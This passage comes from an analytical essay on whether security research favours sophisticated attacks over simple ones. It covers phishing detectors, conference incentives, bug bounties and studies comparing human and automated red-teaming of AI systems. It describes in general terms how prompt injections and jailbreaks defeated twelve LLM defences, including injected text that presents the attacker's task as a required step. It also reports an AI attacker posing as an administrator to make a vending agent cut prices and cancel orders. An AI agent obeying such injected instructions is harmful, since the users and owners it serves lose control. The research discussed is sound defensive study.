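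This makes invisible changes more useful to a phisher than to someone who wants to disable a stop sign, the case that Gilmer and colleagues discussed. A phisher can make such a change by computing a perturbation or by making a logo load two seconds late, which probably takes much less work.

### Intrusion and malware detectors

Network intrusion detectors search traffic for signs of an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks on these detectors are impractical, because a real intruder has no white-box access and the detectors are not built to answer an outsider's queries. The features the detectors measure also depend on one another. For example, an intruder who sends extra packets to change one measurement also changes the total amount of data and perhaps the length of the connection, and the traffic still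 has to carry out the attack. The paper describes blind changes as more practical, since an attacker can make them without knowing anything about the model.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models change over time. If a detector's owner keeps retraining it, a weakness an intruder found last month may be gone.

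These arguments explain why an intruder might not bother with gradients, but they are not observations of intruders. The two papers, from 2023 and 2026, say that nobody has found a real attacker using gradients, but both cite a single search, made in 2022 by Apruzzese and colleagues. The detailed evidence in that search came from phishing pages rather than network traffic.

Some attackers could also get similar results without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a laboratory attack that uses gradients to find promising changes and then tries many candidates. According to the paper, a real attacker might instead use trial and error throughout, making random changes and keeping the best. Gradients make the search more efficient, but both methods look for the same kind of weakness. A developer who dismissed the laboratory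 result because criminals do not use gradients could leave open a weakness that criminals might find by guessing.

### Whether any attacker computes gradients

Researchers cannot tell from a phishing page alone how the attacker made it. An odd-looking logo could result from optimisation, trial and error or luck. Apruzzese and colleagues hope that forensic methods may eventually distinguish these cases, but say that for now the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

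The researchers' sample would be too small to rule out occasional gradient-based attacks even if they could recognise every optimised page. If 3% of the pages they sampled from came from such attacks, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. If they could recognise only half of the optimised pages, they would have the same chance of finding none when the share was 6%. Neither figure covers pages that the detector confidently passed as genuine.

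The people who build machine-learning systems may not be looking for such attacks either. In one of several surveys summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies in 2020 about attacks on machine learning, and most did not know how to respond. A year later, Boenisch and colleagues found that many developers had never thought about securing their models. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, they generally replied, "Why do so?"

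Someone who has weighed the risk sensibly could give that reply, but a developer who has never considered an attack is unlikely to notice or report one. Practitioners' low concern is therefore poor evidence that the attacks do not happen. Forecasts of widespread attacks have not been reliable either. Gartner, a research company, predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues searched in 2022 and found no sign of anything on that scale.

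Lack of access cannot fully explain the missing cases. Sun and colleagues reported in 2021 that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps they studied did not protect their models at all. Anyone who copies an unprotected model from a phone can calculate gradients on it.

An argument on Twitter in July 2022 suggests that the two sides were partly thinking of different attackers. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that if somebody deployed most of the published attacks at scale, his company would block them within a few hours. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, answered that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some ways of building a detector were much less secure than others, and had never meant to defeat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that companies give priority to mass attacks, while academics often imagine a subtle attacker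 in their papers. A few hours may be plenty of time to get a single file into a single company, even if it is too short to be of use to a criminal who wants thousands of victims.

Gradient-based attacks are probably rare, less because evidence of them is missing than because attackers have easier alternatives. Phishers can get past some detectors by imitating a brand that is not on the detector's list, or by removing or blurring a logo, so most of them would gain little from optimisation. That could change if companies fixed these weaknesses.

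Evidence about phishing filters is a poor guide to jailbreaks. A phisher may never learn whether a filter blocked the message, whereas a person trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot sees each refusal at once and can reword the request. Quick feedback makes guessing by hand easier, which reduces the need for gradients, but it also makes the guessing easier to automate.

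## Whether publication rules cause the neglect

Researchers may have left attacks as simple as the late-loading logo untested because of the way conferences choose papers. Academic careers in computer security depend heavily on publishing at a few conferences, where a programme committee of researchers reads the submissions and rejects most of them. IEEE S&P 2026 accepted 253 of 1,995 submissions, about one in eight, according to *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a committee member. If committees prefer sophisticated attacks, researchers have a strong reason to work on them.

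### What reviewers mean by novelty

Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, interviewed 21 people who had served on such committees. They had invited 70 at random from 313 researchers who had served at least twice between 2015 and 2019. Nineteen interviewees said they check whether a paper is novel. Correctness, the next most common test, came up in nine interviews, and only three people mentioned whether the work was practical.

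The reviewers did not agree on what novelty is. Some looked for a new problem, others for a new method or a new insight, and one judged how interesting the paper was. Another called novelty "definitely subjective". These differences matter for simple attacks. A reviewer who wants a new technique will probably reject a study of callers who fool help desks, because deceiving people by telephone is an old technique, but one who wants a new insight might accept the study if it explained why help desks keep resetting passwords for strangers.

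The same reviewers gave 52 reasons for rejecting a paper. "Incremental papers" and "trivial advancement" could count against a simple attack, while "lacking real world applicability" could count against a sophisticated one. Nobody listed an attack being too easy to carry out as a reason, and one reason given was "unnecessary obfuscation". But these are reviewers' accounts of their own habits. A reviewer who is impressed by difficult mathematics may not realise it, and the interviews cannot show how the reviewers voted.

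Some researchers defend putting novelty before danger. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) asks for more realistic tests of attacks on anonymised data, and expects these to make many attacks look less severe. It still recommends that committees judge an attack paper mainly by its "novelty and academic interest, not its risk severity", because an attack that is harmless now may inspire a dangerous one later. Under that rule, a familiar attack that hurts thousands of people ranks below a new one that has hurt nobody, but a simple attack is not penalised as long as it is new.

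The IEEE S&P reviewer describes a different obstacle. The conference accepted two of the 20 submissions in the reviewer's batch. Many of the others reported real, previously unknown flaws, but they read like technical write-ups. They described what the team had attacked and found, without a precise research question, a careful threat model or a reason to think that the finding applied elsewhere. Sophisticated attacks have to meet this standard too, but it may be harder to meet with a simple one, because researchers learn little from fooling one help desk with one call and would have to test many. One of the two accepted papers was also close to a write-up, but the committee took it because the flaws it reported were so serious.

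### Two papers that reviewers found unoriginal

In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner wrote a paper on using gradient descent to fool image classifiers. Carlini recalls that they thought the attack was too simple to impress anyone and planned to send the paper to a workshop. When the workshop postponed its deadline, they submitted it to the EuroS&P conference instead. One early reviewer wrote a single sentence telling them to try a machine-learning conference, and another said the paper was not interesting. The final reviewers complained of "no real insights" and "limited novelty", and EuroS&P rejected it. IEEE S&P published the paper in 2017, and by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever published at a computer security conference.

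These reviewers may have wrongly assumed that a simple idea contributed little. Although the idea was simple, the attack needed full access to the model and thousands of steps of computation, so it was sophisticated by the definition used here. Carlini later thought the attack too complicated because of extra components that had each improved the results by only about 5%. He had added them to get the best possible performance, and he does not say that he did it to please reviewers. The rejection is also a single case, which he tells partly from memory, and another leading conference soon accepted the paper.

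Reviewers could do more to discourage such additions. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that they ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" It says they should favour a paper that gets an improvement from one simple idea and reports two negative results over one that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing each separately.

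In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues got round thirteen defences with well-known tools. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviews are public. One reviewer listed the use of existing tools as a weakness and wrote that "the technical part is not novel". The reviewer also doubted the paper's significance, because earlier work had already broken many defences, but praised its classification of attack strategies as apparently new. A second reviewer, who identified as a security expert, thought the paper was important because it exposed how poor the published defences were, but complained that the paper did not say precisely what each attacker could do.

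The authors replied that relying on existing techniques was a strength, because new ones would have wrongly suggested that designers had lacked the tools to test their defences properly. In the authors' view, designers had used the available tools badly. After several rounds of discussion, the reviewers agreed that the paper had value, "although being not perfect", and NeurIPS accepted it.

The objection to known techniques was therefore real, but the authors could overcome it because they had broken thirteen defences and could draw a general lesson from them. Someone who had broken only one defence with the same tools would have had less to offer, and might have met the same objection and been rejected.

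### Why benchmarks favour computed attacks

Researchers also choose projects by what they can measure. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences in 2019–2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted human effort. One priced the projectors its attack needed, which started at a few hundred dollars, and the other two calculated that their queries would cost a few dollars.

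Apruzzese and colleagues also report that 63% of the 88 papers tested their methods on images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only a fifth included experiments on real machine-learning systems. The share using images fell from more than three-quarters in 2019 to about half in 2021. The share that measured the resources used or performance lost, usually as queries or accuracy, rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the next two years.

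A fixed benchmark and a public model make a computed attack easy to publish. The researcher downloads a standard set of images and a model that others have attacked, keeps the usual limit on how much each image can be changed, and reports the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Anyone can repeat the experiment without asking permission, and the images and the model will be the same next year. If the success rate on 10,000 images rises from 20% for the previous best attack to 22% for the new one, the improvement is clear, because the sampling error on each figure is only about 0.4 percentage points.

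A test of a deployed system has none of these advantages. The owner may refuse permission or change the system during the test. A second team that gets a different result cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake or the system has since improved. There may also be no earlier result to compare against, and reviewers list "not comparing against competing solutions" as a reason for rejection.

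Studies of attacks on people also need large samples. Suppose one telephone script persuades 20% of help desks to reset a password and a new script persuades 30%. This difference matters far more to a company than two percentage points on a set of photographs, but researchers would need about 290 calls with each script to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Benchmarks can therefore draw researchers towards computed attacks even if no reviewer prefers them. VUSec, a university research group, lists common mistakes in *Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research*, including tuning a system for benchmarks only, assuming an unrealistic attacker and solving a problem that does not exist. The group admits to having made several of the mistakes on its list. It worries that some are becoming so common that reviewers no longer object, because "everybody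 is doing it". When members of the group wrote a paper on flawed benchmarking, conferences rejected it, often harshly, until EuroS&P accepted it in 2019.

### Attack papers and defence papers

Security conferences do seem to like papers about attacks on AI. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 literature reviews and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defences. After removing duplicates he had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. The balance depended on where they had appeared:

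| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

The first four are the leading academic security conferences, and Apruzzese and colleagues searched the same four. They also found more attack papers (64) than defence papers (24), and their count does not depend on which papers later reviews cited.

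Zhang's overall ratio is less reliable than the contrast between venues, because it depends on which reviews he included. Before he removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks would lower the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out instead one review of defences with mathematical guarantees would raise it to 1.92. Zhang accepts that his figures may reflect how reviewers of the literature present the field, as well as what researchers produce.

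None of these numbers measures simplicity, because each attack paper counts once whether the attack took a week of computation or one typed sentence. Zhang explains the imbalance by arguing that an attack paper can qualify as novel by applying a known technique to a new target, whereas a defence has to withstand attackers who adapt to it. If he is right, a researcher with a simple attack on a new chatbot should have little trouble meeting the standard for novelty.

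### Hacker conferences and bug bounties

If academic peer review caused the neglect, conferences without it should cover different topics. *Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2024) compared 9,728 abstracts from the four academic conferences and six industry ones, mostly from 2014 to 2022. DEF CON, a large hacker conference, covered much the same topics as the academic conferences. It was the only one of the ten with more talks on attack than on defence.

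The similarity is modest evidence against peer review as the main cause. Walter and colleagues used a language model to sort the abstracts, and it agreed with human readers on 92.4% of a sample of 264 when classifying talks as offensive, defensive or neutral. Sorting offensive talks by technique was less reliable, with two automatic methods agreeing on only 67% of classifications. The technique categories describe the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing credentials, so a phone call and an elaborate exploit can fall into the same category. Organisers of hacker conferences also choose among proposals, and they may favour surprising techniques as much as academic reviewers do.

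Walter and colleagues found more defensive than offensive abstracts at the four academic conferences, while Zhang found the reverse at the same conferences. Zhang covered only AI, whereas Walter and colleagues covered all of computer security, so the preference for attacks may be specific to AI.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, have a novelty rule too. Google (2023) published criteria for AI flaws that give no reward for issues the company already knows about, or for getting a model to give a harmful answer that is already available online. Later programmes exclude whole classes of attack. A Google programme that pays up to $20,000 excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI's *safety bug bounty* also excludes jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse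 with a new bug bounty* quotes the company's example of a jailbreak that only makes the model use rude language.

These exclusions apply equally to a jailbreak that somebody typed in a minute and one that took a day to compute. They probably discourage more simple attacks than sophisticated ones, because most amateurs can only type their attacks, but they do not reward sophistication itself. A company also has a sensible reason for them, because it can pay once for a coding error and correct it, whereas a user can often reword a blocked jailbreak and claim another payment.

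The bounty programme 0din comes closer to penalising a simple method. It rates an attack on an AI agent as high severity if the attack works as soon as the agent processes a document, and as low severity if the attack must first persuade a person to do something. Other things being equal, that order is right, since the person may refuse. But the callers who got into large companies relied on persuasion throughout, so a scale that always puts persuasion at the bottom would underrate their attacks.

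### Which intrusions security companies write about

Security companies also publish reports on particular groups of intruders, and these reports are a major source for academics who study conflict between states. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 such reports from 2009 to 2018 and 71 from independent research centres. They argue that the commercial reports are mainly advertisements. A company that publicly analyses a dramatic intrusion shows potential customers how skilled its staff are. A researcher at one such company told them that a case "needs to be something unique", such as a zero-day or an unusual tactic, to appear in a public report.

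Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society (activists, journalists and charities), and 22 focused on such attacks. These victims have little money for security products, and intruders can often reach them by simple methods. Maschmeyer and colleagues examined 57 commercial reports on APT28, a group that the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence, and found that nine mentioned its use of phishing to collect passwords.

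Commercial reports left out an even cheaper campaign entirely. From early 2016 to mid-2017, an attacker with basic technical skills tried to steal the email passwords of Tibetan activists, at a total cost that researchers estimated at about $1,000. Six months after an independent centre described the campaign, a company reported on the same attacker, who was by then using more sophisticated methods.

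This is the most direct evidence that publishers prefer unusual attacks, and these publishers do not answer to a programme committee. However, the neglected attacks were cheap and their victims were poor and often little known. Either fact could explain a company's lack of interest, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of sophistication. Maschmeyer and colleagues say that their data do not allow a causal analysis and that there is no accepted measure of sophistication. The quotation about uniqueness comes from their only formal interview.

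The bias can still reach academic research. A researcher who learns about intruders from such reports will find zero-days heavily overrepresented, and may choose what to study accordingly. Annual surveys such as Verizon's help correct this because they count routine break-ins that no company would write up individually.

### Access, ethics and curiosity

Lack of access to real systems could explain much of the pattern, even if reviewers are not biased. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that most researchers attack models they built themselves because companies rarely let them test commercial ones. None of the papers in their sample reported an attack on a real system like the one Facebook uses against spam. Companies usually keep such systems behind confidentiality agreements. But lack of access cannot fully explain the pattern, because anyone can test a public chatbot by typing into it.

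Ethics rules make some of the simplest attacks hard to study. To learn how often help desks reset passwords for strangers, a researcher would have to deceive employees who have not agreed to take part and who might be disciplined for their mistakes. An ethics board could refuse, or insist on the employer's consent, and an employer who consents may warn the staff. By contrast, a study that perturbs stock photographs to fool a model deceives no people. Reviewers add to the difficulty. Poor ethical safeguards in studies of people are among the reasons for rejection that Soneji and colleagues collected, though few would want reviewers to stop rejecting papers on those grounds.

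Researchers may also find sophisticated attacks more interesting. Carlini writes that he enjoys working on "whatever random problem I want, regardless of its importance". He had spent the first half of his doctorate writing attack papers, and he turned to neural networks when the subject was fashionable and many easy ideas were unexplored. These reasons don't depend on what a programme committee rewards, except that a subject becomes fashionable partly because conferences publish papers on it.

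### Simple attacks that leading conferences accepted

Conferences do publish simple attacks. EuroS&P accepted the paper on late-loading logos. Earlier, in 2021, it published a paper by Pajola and Conti with "a simple evasion attack" in its title. Their attack changed certain characters in a text so that Google Translate mistranslated it. In 2020, ACM CCS accepted a study by Nassi and colleagues, who guessed that self-driving systems give priority to human shapes. They projected flat images in front of real cars, and the cars stopped.

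Projecting a picture onto a road takes little skill, but Apruzzese and colleagues think most academics could not have run the study because it required access to the cars. A simple attack may therefore be more expensive to test than a sophisticated attack on a public model, which may need only a graduate student and a rented processor. This difference could keep work on simple attacks unpublished even if reviewers welcomed it.

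All three attacks were also new when the conferences accepted them. Their acceptance shows that reviewers don't reject every simple attack, but reviewers may still favour novelty and turn away attacks everybody already knows, such as stolen passwords and deceptive phone calls. That preference would explain the lack of papers on those known attacks better than it would explain why nobody tested a late-loading logo for years.

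### What would show a causal effect

Published papers alone cannot show whether publication rules cause the neglect, because they do not show what reviewers rejected. Suppose a conference publishes 90 papers on sophisticated attacks and 10 on simple ones. It may have received 900 submissions on sophisticated attacks and 100 on simple ones, and accepted 10% of each. Or it may have received 600 and 400, and accepted 15% of the first group and 2.5% of the second. The programme would look the same in both cases, but reviewers would be a likely cause of the imbalance only in the second.

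Conferences have the submissions and decisions needed to test whether reviewers favour sophisticated attacks. With the authors' consent, people who did not know the decisions could score each submitted attack for the expertise, money, access and computation it requires, much as evaluators score attacks on smartcards. They would also need to score the quality of the experiments and whether the attack was new, since a low acceptance rate for simple attacks might mean only that the papers about them were weaker. If simple attacks were accepted less often than sophisticated ones of equal quality and novelty, that would suggest reviewers are biased against them.

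If papers on sophisticated attacks were accepted at 12.6%, the rate in a recent IEEE S&P cycle, and papers on simple attacks at half that rate, the comparison would need about 340 submissions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. IEEE S&P received nearly 2,000 submissions for 2026, but many were not about attacks, so several conferences would probably have to pool their records.

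Researchers could separate simplicity from quality more cleanly with an experiment. They would write two versions of a paper with the same target, success rate and threat model. One version would use a simple attack, and the other would add an unnecessary optimisation step to it. Each reviewer who had agreed to take part would receive one version at random. If the version with the extra step got higher scores, the added sophistication would be the cause.

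Even that experiment would miss researchers who expect a rejection and never start the project. To detect them, someone would have to compare submissions before and after a conference changes its rules, for example by inviting studies of known attacks on deployed systems. If such studies rose from 5% to 12% of its submissions, while those at similar conferences rose from 5% to 6%, the new rule would probably account for about six percentage points. A large rise would mean researchers had already been willing to do this work, while no rise would suggest that access, ethics or lack of interest was holding them back.

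## Whether hand-made or optimised attacks find more flaws

If reviewers prefer optimised attacks, the preference does most harm where hand-made attacks would have found flaws that optimised ones miss. The best evidence comes from studies that try both methods on the same target. A person writes each attempt in a hand-made attack, while in an optimised attack a program produces many candidates, scores them and builds on the best, with or without gradients. Hand-made attacks are usually simple and optimised ones usually sophisticated, but the results can look alike because a program can also search through ordinary English sentences.

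### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best, and for most they succeeded in over 90% of test cases. These five defences give an idea of the range:

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated attacks (share of test cases) |
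|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search: over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by optimisation | Gradients: 96%; reinforcement learning: 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Search: 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | Search: 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search: 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

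In the search method, one language model rewrites earlier attempts, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the most promising attempts for the next round. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself, rewarding it for attempts that score well.

Many of the successful prompts read like office notices. A typical one presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies, so the search seems to have been good mainly at finding wording that made a known trick work on a particular target.

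### Why gradients work better on images

Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, and they consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. On images, however, gradient-based programs that needed little compute broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

Their explanation is that text does not allow small steps. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change text by replacing a word, or part of a word, with another. Even a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour a lot, in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose the attacker wants to make (x − 3)² as small as possible, and x is now 2, which gives 1. The gradient is negative, so the attacker should raise x. If x is the brightness of a pixel, the attacker can raise it to 2.1, which gives 0.81. If x stands for a word and the next available word is at 6, following the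 gradient gives 9, which is worse than the starting value of 1.

The best-known gradient-based attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), avoids this problem by using gradients only to shortlist replacements, which it then tries out. In its original form, it runs 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to produce a string of about 20 words or word fragments. By comparison, the search method stopped after at most 800 queries.

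### One person or five hundred

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that an AI agent would come across while working for a user, watched what the agent did, and tried again. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a defence with a particular model. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29.

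"Collectively" makes a big difference. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

A company that hired one of these people would have a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Fewer than 500 people usually attempted any one scenario in the contest, and their attempts were not fully independent, but the pooled figure is still weak evidence of what a single tester would achieve.

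Nasr and colleagues therefore also compared the search with the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than it. Someone who attempts every scenario is probably more committed than the average contestant, so an ordinary participant might have done worse still.

The search ran only once on each scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, a second run would raise the overall success rate to 90%. But the search may always break the same 20 scenarios and never the other nine, in which case repeating it would add nothing. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect several independent runs to help significantly.

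Success rates look very different when measured per attempt. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest in which people got every agent to violate its policies, though about 3% of attempts succeeded (60,000 violations from more than 2 million attempts).

### What equal budgets would show

The prizes in Nasr and colleagues' contest came to $500 per challenge, but most of the labour was unpaid. If 500 people had each spent four hours, their labour would have been worth $120,000 at $60 an hour. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same money or the same hours, and count the scenarios each broke.

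Which method finds more flaws could depend on the budget. Suppose a human tester costs $60 an hour and has a 20% chance of breaking any given scenario in each hour. Each run of an automated search costs $15 and has a 20% chance of breaking any given scenario in one half of the set, but can never break those in the other half. With $60 per scenario, the tester breaks 20% of them and four search runs break 30%. With $600 per scenario, the tester breaks 89%, while the search cannot exceed 50%. A study that tested only one budget would miss this reversal.

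Contests often count queries instead, which makes sense if a target blocks attackers after a few failures. But query counts leave out labour. In the 2021 phishing contest described by Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed contestant used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

### When people choose to automate

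*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied a public website where people practise attacking language models. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. The researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of cases where they used some automation and 47.6% of cases where they worked only by hand.

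These figures do not show that automating would have helped the people who worked by hand. Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. The comparison also partly reflects persistence, because Mulla and colleagues began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Somebody who gave up after five tries therefore normally counted as a manual failure.

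Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. If every attempt, manual or automated, had the same 0.5% chance of success, 8 attempts would succeed 4% of the time and 472 would succeed 91% of the time. The number of attempts alone could therefore produce a much larger gap than the one Mulla and colleagues found. Being able to make so many attempts is still an advantage of automation, since few people would try 614 times, as the program did to extract protected data from a chatbot.

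Manual solutions were often faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, though people had little reason to write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes. On the hardest challenge, which attracted 55,201 attempts, 4% of manual cases and 6% of automated ones succeeded.

AI agents can now automate attacks themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 challenges on which leading models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult tasks.

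### Repeated sampling and trained attackers

The simplest way to automate attacks is to have a language model write many of them separately and try them all, much like a contest in which hundreds of people work without talking to one another. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with letting the model see the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both methods broke more test cases as the number of queries grew. For the same number of queries, the model that saw its earlier results broke more, and its advantage tended to grow as the number of queries increased.

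OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models by having it practise against defenders that were learning at the same time. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from an earlier contest, replacing the human-written attacks with its own. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and humans in 13%.

The 13% comes from attacks already on file, which their writers could not revise, whereas GPT-Red could test and improve each attack against the target before submitting it. People as a group might therefore be able to break more than 13% of the scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made over 271,000 attempts in the original contest, of which 8,648 succeeded, and that they broke all 13 models. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the human attacks when it could not query the target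 and much better when it could, so some of GPT-Red's advantage came from feedback rather than its special training.

Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it would not consider. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of training a recent production model. A comparison with people at equal cost would have to include a share of the training cost, which would be small if OpenAI used GPT-Red on many systems.

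Some of the attacks GPT-Red found were ordinary. Wallace and colleagues tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, offer a newly ordered item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. It posed as a trusted administrator, much as the callers who fool help desks pose as employees.

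### AI agents and professionals on a live network

The most realistic comparison for ordinary computer networks is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents each looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals worked for about ten hours each, and the researchers scored the first ten hours of two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. The better version found nine valid flaws and came second overall. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as an average professional. The other version cost $18 an hour and came seventh, and only 55% of its reports were valid.

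The scoring favoured difficult attacks by awarding points for how technically complex a flaw was to find and exploit, as well as for its severity. Lin and colleagues write that they deliberately departed from the usual preference for easily exploited flaws. If only severity had counted, the winner and the person who came fourth would have swapped places, and ARTEMIS would still have come second.

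Pooling matters here too, because the ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them but none found more than 13. They received $2,000 each, and the $20,000 total would have paid for about 21 full runs of the better version of ARTEMIS. Nobody knows whether those runs would have found 49 different flaws, because they might have kept finding the same ones.

The professionals and the agents missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Both versions of ARTEMIS, but none of the professionals, broke into an old server. The professionals gave up when modern browsers would not load the server's page, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line. When the researchers gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed,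 it found each of them at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was knowing what to look for.

Lin and colleagues ran too few tests to conclude firmly whether hand-made or optimised attacks were better. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 attacks by language models on one target, recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. Even with 30 runs, a measured success rate of 61% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

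The rules also barred both sides from phishing or otherwise deceiving staff, which is how callers got into large companies. The IT department knew about the test and allowed some actions it would normally have blocked, which probably helped both sides.

### A malware detector

Gradients did much better against part of Gmail's malware detector. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to the right scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, gradient-guided changes to 13 bytes made Magika misidentify files of seven common types 90% of the time, and the files still worked. With Google's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail between two of their own accounts. They also had to remove ".pdf"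 from its name, because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner.

Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, and each can be changed to 255 other values. There are 391,680 possible changes to a single byte and about 77 billion to a pair. An attacker who changes bytes at random will rarely find a combination that works, whereas gradients show which bytes matter most. Trial and error takes longer than using gradients, but an attacker could do it privately because the public copy of Magika was the same as the one in Gmail.

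Google has since changed its version so that attacks developed on the public copy rarely work against it. Even a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Random changes can still fool the new version if the attacker alters a large number of bytes. That may not be difficult, since the changes go in parts of the file that do not affect how it works. The researchers accept that the number of bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Attacks that use gradients therefore have a clear advantage by the study's measure, but perhaps a smaller one for a criminal.

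### Which targets favour which method

The attack on Magika adapted GCG, the method that Nasr and colleagues found unreliable against language models. Files and text both consist of separate units that an attacker cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, but files also have bytes that an attacker can change freely without affecting what the file does, much as small changes to pixels leave a picture recognisable. A prompt has less room for such changes because its wording has to persuade the model. Gradients are therefore most useful against image classifiers and file scanners, provided the attacker has the model or a close copy.

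Programs that write and revise ordinary text are usually the better way to automate attacks on chatbots and AI agents. They work best when they can make many attempts and check whether each one worked. In 2025 the best individual in Nasr and colleagues' contest still did slightly better than their automated search, but GPT-Red's results suggest that most individual testers would now do worse than a program trained to attack, at least on a well-defined task that allows many attempts.

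People have an advantage when success is hard to define. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program had to make a model produce a certain phrase, and it learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. A person would have seen that this revealed nothing useful about the defence. People are also more likely to find flaws that nobody has told the program to look for, or that involve an interface it cannot use.

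## Whether sophisticated attacks become cheap and common

Research on an expensive attack proves useful if criminals later adopt the attack. Criminals have used some attacks for large-scale theft within a few years of a mathematical paper describing them, while other attacks have stayed in the laboratory for decades.

### From paper to tool

The attack on WEP, the first widely used encryption for wireless networks, spread quickly. In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described how an eavesdropper could work out a network's secret key from its traffic, though they had not tried this on a real network. Another team did within weeks. That summer, programmers released AirSnort, a free program that collected the traffic and calculated the key, so its users did not have to understand the cipher. In 2005 thieves got into the network of the American retailer TJX through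 shops' wireless connections that still used WEP, and went on to steal the details of more than 45 million payment cards.

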